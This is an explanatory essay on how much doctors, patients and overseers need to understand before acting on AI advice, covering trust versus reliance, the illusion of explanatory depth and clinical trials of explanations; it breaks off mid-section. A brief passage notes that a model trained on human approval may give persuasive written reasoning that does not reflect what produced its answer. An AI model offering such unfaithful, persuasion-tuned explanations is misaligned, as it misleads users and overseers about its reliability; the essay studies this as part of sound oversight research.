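# How much must people understand before they follow AI advice? Explanation, informed consent and meaningful human oversight

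## Trust, understanding, consent and oversight

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation, such as a suspected diagnosis or a credit score, and leaves the final decision to that person. Law and professional ethics often expect the person to act with understanding, whether as a patient who consents to treatment, a professional who decides on it, or an overseer who can step in. People disagree about how much understanding is needed, and the disagreement is hard to follow when words like "trust" and "explanation" have several meanings. An invented but ordinary case helps separate them.

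A man comes to an emergency department with a headache after a fall, and the hospital runs his head scan through an AI tool. The tool outputs a 91% probability of acute bleeding, colours the part of the image that did most to raise the score, and recommends surgery. The doctor looks at the coloured area, sees a bright rim where blood might well collect, and finds the explanation convincing. She tells the patient that he has a bleed and that a surgeon should drain it, and he agrees to the operation.

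Perhaps all of this is fine. But it is unclear so far who understood what.

### Three roles, and four things to understand

The doctor is the user of the advice, since she reads the output and acts on it. The patient never sees the screen, but he is the person affected because he has the operation.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity: monitoring an AI system and intervening where necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign someone to the job, and that person has to be trained for it. One of the paper's examples is a head-scan tool much like this one. Radiologists and emergency clinicians use the tool, while a senior radiologist oversees it by auditing diagnoses and a clinical safety officer by watching for drift, a change in the tool's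 performance over time.

One person can hold two of these roles. Gaube and colleagues count a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a single patient as doing oversight in real time, so the emergency doctor may be both user and overseer. The European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, also allows this. In Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the overseer under the Act can be an employee who uses the system for work or an outside party. Someone who consults a mental-health chatbot at home is both the user and the person affected, but the seminar's participants did not count such a person as an overseer. One drawback of combining the roles is that a doctor who is her own overseer has to catch mistakes that she found convincing a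 minute earlier.

The doctor might understand how the model works in general, including what scans it learned from, whether it uses anything besides the image (such as whether the patient takes blood thinners), and how it turns those inputs into a score. If its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, the model is an opaque system, or black box. She might also understand why the model gave this particular output for this scan.

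Another thing to understand is how reliable the tool is and where it fails, including how many real bleeds it misses and whether it does worse on very small ones or on images from older scanners. The answers are track-record evidence, meaning test results that show how often a system is right, for which cases and under which conditions. The last thing to understand is what is at stake in the choice. The surgeon could operate now, or the team could watch the patient and scan him again tomorrow. Each course has its own dangers, and the patient may fear one much more than the other.

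A person can have any one of these without the rest. The doctor could know that the model misses one bleed in twenty without knowing how it works. From the coloured region that impressed her, she can learn something about why the tool gave this output, but almost nothing about its error rate. The patient has little need to know how the model works, but he does have to understand the stakes, because informed consent is voluntary permission from a competent person who has been told, and has understood, what matters to the choice.

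Understanding the bleeding is also different from understanding the model. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that people can use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of the model's computation. The paper adds that people still need to know what the results mean and have evidence that they describe the phenomenon. A doctor can therefore learn something true about a patient's skull from a black-box model, provided that somebody has tested it.

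*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that switching to a simpler kind of model is neither necessary nor sufficient for users to understand the model. The same concept can mean different things to different users, and some users will never have encountered it.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude of expecting a system to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers on human experiments with AI advice and found that researchers still conflate the two. Either can occur without the other. For example, a doctor may distrust a tool but follow it because the hospital's protocol requires her to, or trust it but overrule it in a particular case.

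Researchers want appropriate reliance, in which people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Neither high trust nor high reliance is good in itself. There are four possible outcomes, since the advice can be right or wrong and people can follow or reject it.

| | The doctor follows the advice | The doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
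| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

A rise in trust alone is not a success, as an invented example shows. Suppose the tool classifies each scan as bleed or no bleed and is right on 80 scans out of 100. At first the doctor follows 60 of the 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, which puts 75 cases in the "appropriate" cells (60 followed, 15 rejected). Then the manufacturer adds coloured regions and her trust goes up. She now follows 68 of the right answers and 17 of the wrong ones. She accepts the tool's advice 85 times, up from 65, and would presumably rate it higher on a questionnaire, but she now handles only 71 cases appropriately (68 followed, 3 rejected).

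In this example, a doctor who accepted all the advice without checking it would make 80 correct decisions, more than the careful doctor made before or after the change. Raees and Papangelis don't call that appropriate reliance, because such a user complies with the system without telling good advice from bad. That seems right as a description of her skill. Whether a patient should prefer the skilled doctor with 75 correct decisions to the compliant one with 80 is a harder question, and the table isn't enough to decide it.

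Another weakness of the table is that it records only the doctor's final decision, not what she thought beforehand. If she had already spotted the bleed, the tool's correct answer changed nothing, yet the case counts as appropriate reliance. If she and the tool both missed it independently, the case counts as overreliance, even though she didn't rely on the tool. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed that experimenters ask for a first judgement, show the advice, allow a revision, and look only at cases where the person's first judgement and the AI's advice disagreed. Relative AI reliance measures how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

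In 20 of the 22 papers in the review, participants made a judgement, received advice and could then revise their judgement. A doctor in a busy hospital may well see the scan and the flag at the same time, so there is no first judgement to compare with the final one. Most of the participants were also laypeople (in 20 of the 22 papers), so the figures are weaker evidence about doctors.

Overreliance can arise in more than one way. Raees and Papangelis list automation bias and complacency among its causes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of doing one's own checking. It can occur without an explanation, as when a tired doctor at four in the morning accepts the flag without glancing at the coloured region. The doctor in the example read the explanation and found it convincing. This is explanation-based trust, which means accepting advice because its explanation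 seems to make sense rather than because the adviser has proved reliable. Both can lead to the same wrong decision about a patient, but they probably call for different remedies. Telling people to look more carefully at the screen addresses automation bias, but it may do little about explanation-based trust, which comes from reading what is on the screen and finding it convincing.

### Understanding as an ability

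For the philosopher Alison Hills, understanding depends on what a person is able to do, so the doctor could be persuaded by the advice without understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) presents her example from ethics. Someone may believe that donating to charity is right because people in great need have a claim on our help, but believe it purely on another person's word, with little sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. That person has the correct reason but does not understand, because they lack "cognitive control" over the relationship between the reason and the conclusion. Having that control means being able to follow an explanation, give one in one's own words, and draw conclusions about similar cases.

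Understanding an output means being able to say why the system gave it, what would have changed it, and when it is likely to be wrong. In the scan example, the doctor learns from the screen that the tool raised its score because of the bright rim. That is a fact about the output, but to understand the output she would also have to be able to say what the tool would probably have done with a fainter rim, or none. She would also have to see that a calcium deposit, which is also bright on such a scan, might set off the same flag.

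Some philosophers deny that these abilities make understanding special. Emily Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: not know-how*, argues that ordinary knowledge of facts already involves the same abilities. For example, someone who knows that a traffic light is red would also have got the colour right had it been green, which takes no unusual skill. Kareem Khalifa similarly calls the abilities "especially unspecial". Both accept that people who understand something can answer questions about it and reason from it. They dispute only whether this makes understanding a different kind of state from knowledge, so testing what people can do is a reasonable way to assess their understanding on either view.

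A related disagreement matters more in practice, because it concerns what the doctor can pass on to the patient. People can easily gain knowledge by being told something, such as that the train arrives at 4:15. Hills thinks that understanding mostly can't be passed on this way, because it is an ability and abilities are hard to teach just by talking. Stephen Grimm disagrees. If I ask why you are late and you answer "traffic", I seem to understand at once. On his view, the answer works because I already know enough about cars and roads.

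If Grimm is right, how much a patient can understand from a conversation depends on which of the four things it is about. Most adults can connect "Blood is pressing on your brain, and an operation would let it out" with what they already know. They know very little that would help them make sense of "The model's score came mainly from this region," so a patient who nods at it has most likely learned the words without understanding them.

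People can feel that they understand something without actually understanding it. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped modern thinking about scientific explanation, warned in the 1960s that an explanation can clear up someone's confusion and still be scientifically inadequate. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding.

Researchers who study AI explanations do not always distinguish between how well people feel they understand a system and how well they actually do. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects the questions that such studies put to participants. One asks people to rate the statement that they understand how the system assessed an X-ray finding, which measures their feeling of understanding. Another asks them to name the three factors that most influenced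 a cancer diagnosis. Answers to this question can be checked, but a participant could get it right by reading the top three lines of a chart, without knowing when the diagnosis is likely to be mistaken.

### What an explanation can consist of

For these cases, an explanation is information offered to show why a system gave a particular output or how it generally works. The literature defines the term more loosely. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, gives several definitions of explainability. One is giving users enough information to reconstruct why a system made a prediction, another includes people's ability to understand the explanation, and a third covers everything that makes AI more understandable. The second and third make understanding part of the definition, so nobody using them can ask whether a given explanation produced understanding.

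Four kinds of explanation are common. Feature importance lists the inputs that most influenced an output, often with a number for how much each one raised or lowered it. SHAP and LIME are two common methods for estimating these numbers. Highlighted image regions colour the areas of a picture that most influenced the result, but don't show what about those areas mattered. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the bank would have approved this loan if the applicant had earned 3,000 euros more a year. Written reasoning is prose, usually from a language model, that sets out steps leading to the answer.

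For all four, it matters whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output, or merely plausible, meaning that it sounds right. Correct advice does not show that the explanation is faithful. Raees and Papangelis cite work by Morrison and colleagues on cases where the AI's prediction is correct but its explanation is not, or the reverse. The bright rim may be real blood, but the tool may have raised its score for another reason, such as a marking at the edge of the image. The doctor would then be right about this patient but would misjudge how the tool will behave next time.

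It is also not obvious in advance which kind of explanation helps. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment with loan applications, found that participants who saw counterfactuals understood the AI's output less well than participants who saw no explanation, even though knowing what would have changed an output is part of understanding it. They also understood the explanation itself less well than participants who saw feature-based ones. The statistical evidence is fairly thin (p-values of 0.039 and 0.015), so this is a reason to be cautious about counterfactuals rather than to reject them. One participant found the explanation very helpful but "hard to trust due to not knowing the mechanisms behind the AI", since it covered one output and not how the model works. The review by Raees and Papangelis lists feature-based and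 example-based explanations among the measures that had no effect on whether people relied on AI appropriately.

### Who, what, for what purpose, and how anyone could check

How much someone needs to understand depends on the job. Zhu and colleagues treat adequate understanding as relative to a recipient, an object and a purpose. For example, a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things. They also hold that expressing confidence or finding an explanation clear does not by itself demonstrate understanding, so some form of checking is also needed.

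That leaves four questions to ask whenever people act on AI advice. The first is who must understand (the user, the overseer or the person affected), and the second is what they must understand (the model, this output, its reliability or the stakes). The third is why they need to understand. A patient needs understanding to give or refuse permission, a doctor needs it to tell good advice from bad, and an overseer needs it to know when to step in (and also needs the power to do so). Meaningful human control adds the further purpose of making somebody able to answer for the result. It requires that a system's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person able to bear responsibility for it. The fourth question is how anyone could check that these people understand. In the emergency department, the only evidence so far is that the doctor found the explanation convincing and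 the patient agreed.

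## Whether the feeling of understanding can be trusted

The doctor in the emergency department found the coloured region on the scan convincing. How far she should trust that feeling depends on how often people feel they understand something when they don't. Psychologists have studied this for more than twenty years, mostly with household objects. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil began the work in 2002 with *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, which reported that people think they understand how ordinary devices work much better than they do. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

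### Rating, explaining and rating again

Participants in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments first learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, they trained on a crossbow, with sample explanations showing what a 1, a 4 and a 7 look like. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they next wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009) adds that participants re-rated their original knowledge after each step, so the experimenters could see where confidence dropped.

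Someone might rate her understanding of the zipper a 5 because she has used one every day since childhood. She writes that the slider pushes two rows of teeth together, then finds she can't say what keeps them together once the slider has passed. She lowers her rating to 3.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell strongly at each re-rating, and many were surprised at how little they knew. Keil (2010) recalls in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that people sometimes came up with only one or two correct components for things as simple as cylinder locks and flush toilets. But the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories, as Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) note in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. General boastfulness can't be the whole explanation, because people who think they know the capital of France or how to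 cook pasta are mostly right.

Ylikoski lists four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for people's overestimation of how well they understand things. People looking at a device mistake what they can work out by looking for what they already know. They understand what a part does (brakes stop the car) and assume they also understand the lower-level mechanisms that make it work. They don't know what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't tell how much they are missing. And they rarely have to give explanations, so they have few past failures to learn from.

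All four causes could easily apply to someone reading an AI system's explanation. So could a fifth, which Wilson calls the community-of-knowledge hypothesis: people have trouble telling their own knowledge from other people's. In experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, participants rated their own understanding of made-up phenomena higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomena and that the explanation was easy to obtain.

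Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the effect for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. It is less clear what the fall in ratings means. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had online participants rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. In their second experiment, ratings for the explained device fell from 3.47 to 3.11, and ratings for the other five fell from 3.47 to 3.03. In a control group that typed out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device, ratings fell from 3.56 to 3.37.

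So about half of the fall in ratings came without any explaining. Someone who rates her understanding of helicopters lower after struggling to explain a zipper may just have become more modest, since she hasn't found a gap in what she knows about helicopters. Wilson objects that Meyers and colleagues put all the second ratings on one page, which invites people to compare items, whereas Rozenblit and Keil had people re-rate each item right after explaining it. But in Wilson's own experiment, ratings of unexplained devices also fell, and by more than those of explained ones.

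Wilson also mentions regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the average when people repeat them. It's hard to see how this could explain much of the drop, since it would pull low ratings up as well as high ones down, and here the whole group's average fell.

### Lenders who thought they knew the model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure to AI explanations. Their conference paper predates today's chat assistants and concerns feature importance.

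Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform. A model of 100 decision trees used seven facts about each applicant to predict the risk of default. The screen showed 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet. Cells were red for facts that raised the predicted risk and blue for facts that lowered it, with stronger colours for bigger effects. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points from the base value of 32%. Participants could call up another 16 requests, or invent an applicant and see the model's prediction.

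The researchers ran the study twice, once with 40 people from a university mailing list, whom a moderator guided by video call, and once with 107 people recruited online, who had to have a degree and worked alone. The online group first spent up to five minutes with the predictions and no explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, took an eight-question test, and saw the answers. For six questions, participants chose which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall in. For the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk.

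After each step, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they also understood the effect of each value and how the features interact.

| Average self-rating in Chromik and colleagues | With a moderator (40 people) | Online, alone (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
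| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test, before seeing the answers | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On the test, the moderated group got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. So people had learned something, but only enough to get about one more question right than if they had guessed.

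The online group's first rating is perhaps the most striking number in the table, because participants rated themselves above the level for knowing which features matter most before they had seen any explanations. The explanations then raised their ratings by 0.42 points. After seeing their mistakes, they rated themselves lower than they had at the start.

Writing an explanation lowered confidence only in the moderated group. Those participants spent 10.9 minutes on it, presumably trying harder because somebody was watching, while the online participants, who worked alone, spent 6.7 minutes. Answering the test questions didn't lower confidence in either group, and average ratings rose slightly. After seeing the answers, 67% of the online participants and 45% of the moderated ones lowered their ratings. Repeated rating is unlikely to explain this. Meyers and colleagues found that rating twice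 lowered confidence slightly in their control group, but the online participants had already re-rated themselves twice with almost no change.

Six participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest where the false confidence came from. They noticed that the effect of one feature in the model could depend on another, but misjudged how much this mattered. Some remembered a striking pattern, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high-risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also had an effect. Some assumed that if more dependents pushed the risk one way, still more would push it further. When a case broke the pattern, they judged the model illogical.

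Everyone who took the test had already seen explanations, so the study can't show how much they learned from them. The test also covered the model as a whole, while each explanation covered a single prediction. A lender deciding on a single loan may not need to predict how the model would treat other applicants, and the participants made no lending decisions. The test would be fairer for someone overseeing the model, who does need some idea of what it will do next.

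### The same words from a chatbot

A chatbot can explain almost anything on request, which might strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests, for example, that people may feel they already "know" whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* tested the idea with 102 university students.

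All the students saw four questions and predicted how well they could explain the answers. One group first asked a customised version of ChatGPT for explanations, which the experimenters had fixed in advance. Another group received the same texts without a chatbot, and a control group received no explanations. The students then wrote their own explanations and rated them. The experimenters measured the illusion by how far those ratings fell short of the predictions.

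The gap was biggest in the chatbot group. The researchers also concluded from coders' evaluations and text measures that these students wrote less accurate explanations than the students who had read the texts directly. Both groups had the same words to read, so the difference must have come from asking the chatbot, from knowing that the words came from a chatbot, or from how carefully the students read them.

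This is one preprint, with about 34 students per group if the groups were equal, and its abstract ranks the groups without giving effect sizes. Some of the text measures, such as length and variety of vocabulary, are also poor guides to whether an explanation is correct. The result is interesting mainly because the design separates the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the text it wrote.

The students also differed from the lenders in that they had to understand a topic rather than a model. The emergency doctor could overrate her understanding of the bleed because a fluent paragraph described it, or of the tool because it showed her a coloured region.

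### Should anyone listen to the feeling at all?

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that the feeling of understanding is not a mark of a good explanation. In his view, an explanation is good if it gets the causes right, whether or not it satisfies the listener. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe presumably felt that they understood the planets, but their explanation was wrong. Trout traced the feeling largely to two well-known biases, overconfidence and hindsight bias, the second of which makes an outcome look predictable once people know it.

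Ylikoski agrees that the feeling is unreliable but thinks that Trout used the wrong evidence. Trout cited no studies of how people judge explanations. He relied on research into a general human bias towards overconfidence, which other psychologists have criticised on theoretical and methodological grounds. Keil's experiments avoid those criticisms because they find a specific error about explanations. In Ylikoski's view, they show that the feeling is a poor gauge of understanding, but not that the notion of understanding is worthless. Like Hills, he treats understanding as an ability, which other people can test.

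He also argues that scientists suffer from the illusion. They often have no expert answer to compare with their own, and journals give detailed instructions for presenting methods and data but none for presenting explanations. Much of what "science understands" is understood by other people, and a scientist's own feeling of understanding gives her no access to it. Similarly, the engineers who built the emergency doctor's tool may understand very well why it misses small bleeds, but her feeling of clarity can't reflect what they know.

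But even if the feeling is too strong on average, it might still carry information. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy still shows which of two people weighs more. Most of the experiments with zippers and loans show that people rate their understanding too highly. They give less evidence about whether people feel surer of the things they do understand. To dismiss the feeling altogether, Trout would have to show that people feel no surer of those things than of things they don't understand.

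Stephen Grimm's *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009) argues that the feeling of understanding can be reliable when a person's background beliefs are accurate. Roughly, the feeling signals that a new explanation fits what the person already believes. Earth-centred astronomers found wrong explanations convincing mainly because those explanations fitted their false picture of the heavens.

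If Grimm is right, the doctor can put some trust in her sense that the bright rim looks like blood, because she has seen many scans and learned how most of them turned out. Her sense that the tool "looked at the right place" feels much the same, but she has much less reason to trust it, because she has far fewer accurate beliefs about how image models fail. The lenders had a similar problem. Some expected each feature to move the model's output steadily in one direction, but this model's features didn't.

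Henk de Regt objected to Trout on different grounds in *Making Sense of Understanding* (2004), arguing that Trout discards too much. He thinks scientists must find a theory intelligible to be able to use it, and he treats this as a skill rather than a feeling of satisfaction. By the test he later developed with Dennis Dieks, a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Someone who understands the kinetic theory of gases can see that heating a sealed container makes the molecules hit the walls harder, so the pressure must rise. On this view, the skill is indispensable, and the feeling has value only so far as it accompanies the skill.

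De Regt's test transfers easily to AI advice. A user who understands a credit model should be able to say, without running it, whether a longer credit history would raise or lower a particular applicant's score. Chromik and colleagues used a similar test when they asked people to pick the riskiest of three applicants.

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that because nobody has time to investigate everything, people often treat a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought about a question enough. Nguyen worries that someone who can manufacture this feeling can end an inquiry early. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories, which explain everything with a few hidden actors, and bureaucratic metrics, which turn something complicated, such as a student's education, into a number.

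Ylikoski describes the same stopping function and finds it useful, because complete understanding would take far too long even where it is possible. A doctor with ten minutes to decide has to stop somewhere. But Nguyen's point adds a danger that a simple error rate doesn't measure. The doctor is less likely to catch a mistake that comes with a clear explanation, because she has none of the puzzlement that might have led her to order another test or phone a colleague.

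### Can a simplified explanation give real understanding?

Explanations like the coloured spreadsheet leave things out on purpose, because a complete explanation would be as hard to follow as the model. This doesn't necessarily make the understanding they give false, since scientists use simplifications all the time. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that exert no forces on each other. No such gas exists, yet the law helps people understand why a warm tyre has a higher pressure than a cold one.

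Will Fleisher builds on this comparison in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He argues that an explanation method such as LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single case, can work as an idealisation. The simple model is false in detail, but it can still show a user what mattered to the output, as long as it omits only what is unimportant for the user's purpose. Andrés Páez had already argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the field should aim at understanding suited to a particular audience and purpose, and that an approximate model can provide it without being literally true.

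Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) is the best-known case against relying on explanations of black box models. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would amount to the same model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and a user can't tell which kind of case she is looking at. In one of Rudin's examples, the regions of a dog picture that a network used as evidence for "Siberian husky" look nearly the same as those it used as evidence for "transverse flute". For important decisions, she wants developers to build models that people can follow directly.

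Rudin's argument from mismatch can't be decisive on its own, because it would count equally against the ideal gas law. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, makes the general point that explanations in a complex world are always incomplete. The difference seems to be whether people know where the simplification fails. Engineers know that the law breaks down at high pressures and low temperatures, and they stop using it there. The lenders in the experiment saw colours that were accurate for the applicant on the screen, but nothing showed them how far the pattern extended, and they applied it to applicants it didn't fit.

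So Fleisher and Páez are probably right that a simplified explanation can give real understanding, and Rudin is right that existing explanations often don't. Developers can answer much of her objection by stating where a simplification stops working. Switching to a simpler model doesn't guarantee understanding, since users can misunderstand that too.

### What being convinced is worth

All this leaves the doctor with a practical question. She is convinced. How much more likely is it that the tool is right?

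Suppose that a system gives the right answer 85% of the time, and that its explanations convince users in 80% of the cases where it is right. (All the figures in this example are invented.) That sounds like a good explainer. But the value of being convinced also depends on how often the explanations convince people when the system is wrong. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

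likelihood ratio = chance of being convinced when the advice is right ÷ chance of being convinced when it is wrong

Suppose an AI's advice has an 85% chance of being right, which means odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. If its explanations convince people in 80% of the cases where it is right and 70% of the cases where it is wrong, a convincing explanation multiplies those odds by 80 ÷ 70, or about 1.14. The odds rise to about 6.5 to 1, a probability of about 87%. A user who feels convinced has therefore learned almost nothing beyond the original 85%.

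If the explanations convince people in only 20% of wrong cases, the ratio is 4, which raises the odds to about 23 to 1 and the probability that the advice is correct to about 96%. A convinced user's risk of a wrong answer drops from 15% to about 4%. The explanations are no more convincing on correct advice than before, so this improvement comes only from their persuading people less often when the advice is wrong.

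A user who isn't convinced by an explanation has good reason to check the advice again, but not to assume it is wrong. In the same calculation, the weak explanations would leave her unconvinced in 215 of 1,000 cases, and the system would be right in 170 of them, or 79%. If she rejected the advice each time, she would reject 170 correct answers to avoid 45 wrong ones. With the better explanations, she would be unconvinced in 290 cases, and the system would still be right in 170 of them, or 59%.

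The user can't estimate this ratio by introspection. The second rate concerns cases where she was convinced and wrong, which at the time feel just like cases where she was convinced and right, so someone has to check later which were which. The experiments in this section don't measure the ratio either, because they tested whether people could predict what a model would do or explain a topic. Trials in which doctors receive both good and bad advice come closer to measuring it.

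### When the feeling carries information

Feedback is the most obvious condition. In the lending study, the answers, not the questions, lowered the online participants' confidence. Feedback about confidence itself may help more. Wilson cites a 2019 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which some participants learned how well their confidence matched their performance, and others learned only how well they had performed. The first group's later judgements of themselves improved more, even on a different task.

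Doctors often find out about some of an AI tool's mistakes but not others. If the tool reports a bleed on a head scan and a surgeon operates, the doctor who followed its advice learns whether there was a bleed. But if the tool misses a bleed and she sends the patient home, he may go to another hospital the next night, and she may never hear about it. Unless her hospital traces such patients, she could see hundreds of scans and still learn little about the bleeds that the tool missed after convincing her there was none.

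Having to explain or predict also helps, though less automatically than the zipper experiments suggest. Writing an explanation made a difference to the lenders who put effort into it, but very little to the others. Wilson reports that reflecting on an explanation lowers people's ratings less than writing one does. When she brought participants back after a week, explaining lowered their ratings again, by more than it had the first time, so a single lesson doesn't seem to cure the illusion. Heck recommends preregistration to scientists because a researcher who writes down her prediction before seeing the data can't later persuade herself that she expected the result. A doctor could likewise write down what she expects the tool to output for a scan before she sees the result.

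However, lowering users' confidence does not by itself help them tell good advice from bad. Suppose an exercise in humility makes users harder to convince, so that the weak explanations now convince them in 40% of cases where the advice is right and 35% where it is wrong. The ratio is still 1.14. Users doubt good and bad advice more, but when they are convinced, the probability that the advice is right is still about 87%. The general modesty that Meyers and colleagues found after people explained an unrelated device could easily work like this. To improve the ratio, an exercise has to increase doubt about bad advice in particular, so people need to learn what bad advice looks like.

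The last condition is that nobody has selected the explanation for its power to persuade. Keil writes that people routinely get false "rushes" of insight when their understanding hasn't improved. The experiment he cites, by Deena Weisberg, Keil and others in 2008, found that irrelevant neuroscience made poor explanations more satisfying to non-experts. A developer who tests several styles of explanation and keeps the one users rate highest may end up selecting for this effect. A company that trains a language model on people's approval may do the same, especially since the model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. If the chosen style convinces users in 95% of the cases where the system is right and 90% of those where it is wrong, they will be more satisfied than ever, but for the system that is right 85% of the time, being convinced will raise the probability of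 a right answer to less than 86%.

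## Trials in which doctors received AI advice with explanations

Researchers can measure how often doctors are convinced by wrong advice (the denominator of the likelihood ratio) only if they give them some wrong advice, and they don't always do so. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, covered only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In a study like that, anything that gets people to agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge whether the advice is correct.

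An explanation can improve a doctor's decisions by making her less likely to reject correct advice or to follow wrong advice. An overall accuracy score combines these two effects, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show that doctors got better at catching the AI's mistakes.

### Heatmaps and named features

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the best-known test of whether explanations protect doctors from wrong AI advice, and published it in JAMA in December 2023. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance at the time called for developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians could review it. Nobody had established that this would help clinicians notice a faulty model.

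The team recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI, to measure how well clinicians did alone, and the next six came with a model's predictions. Clinicians made three assessments per case, and the outcome was the share they got right.

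The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six AI cases. In the other three, the researchers used models they had trained to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For a biased model, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

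*AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the accuracy for each condition. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the effects consistent with the data.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model, no heatmap | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
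| Accurate model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, no heatmap | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than clinicians who didn't, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have helped, but even a 7.2-point gain wouldn't have made up for the accuracy lost with the biased models. Most of that loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patient didn't have.

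Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had thought the explanations were obvious and had expected clinicians to see that something was wrong with the model. Clinicians may have missed this because the heatmap only showed colour over the bones. They had to ask what bones have to do with pneumonia, remember that bones thin with age, and then suspect that the model had learned to infer the patient's age from them. Two-thirds of the participants also didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. The participants were younger than average, and the researchers thought that other kinds of clinician might have understood the heatmaps better.

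Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to fix this weakness of heatmaps. Their system reports what it has found as well as where. It checks a magnified image of a skin lesion for features that dermatologists already use, such as white lines or black dots near the edge, and infers melanoma if it detects at least two of them. The explanation therefore describes a step the system actually takes to reach its answer.

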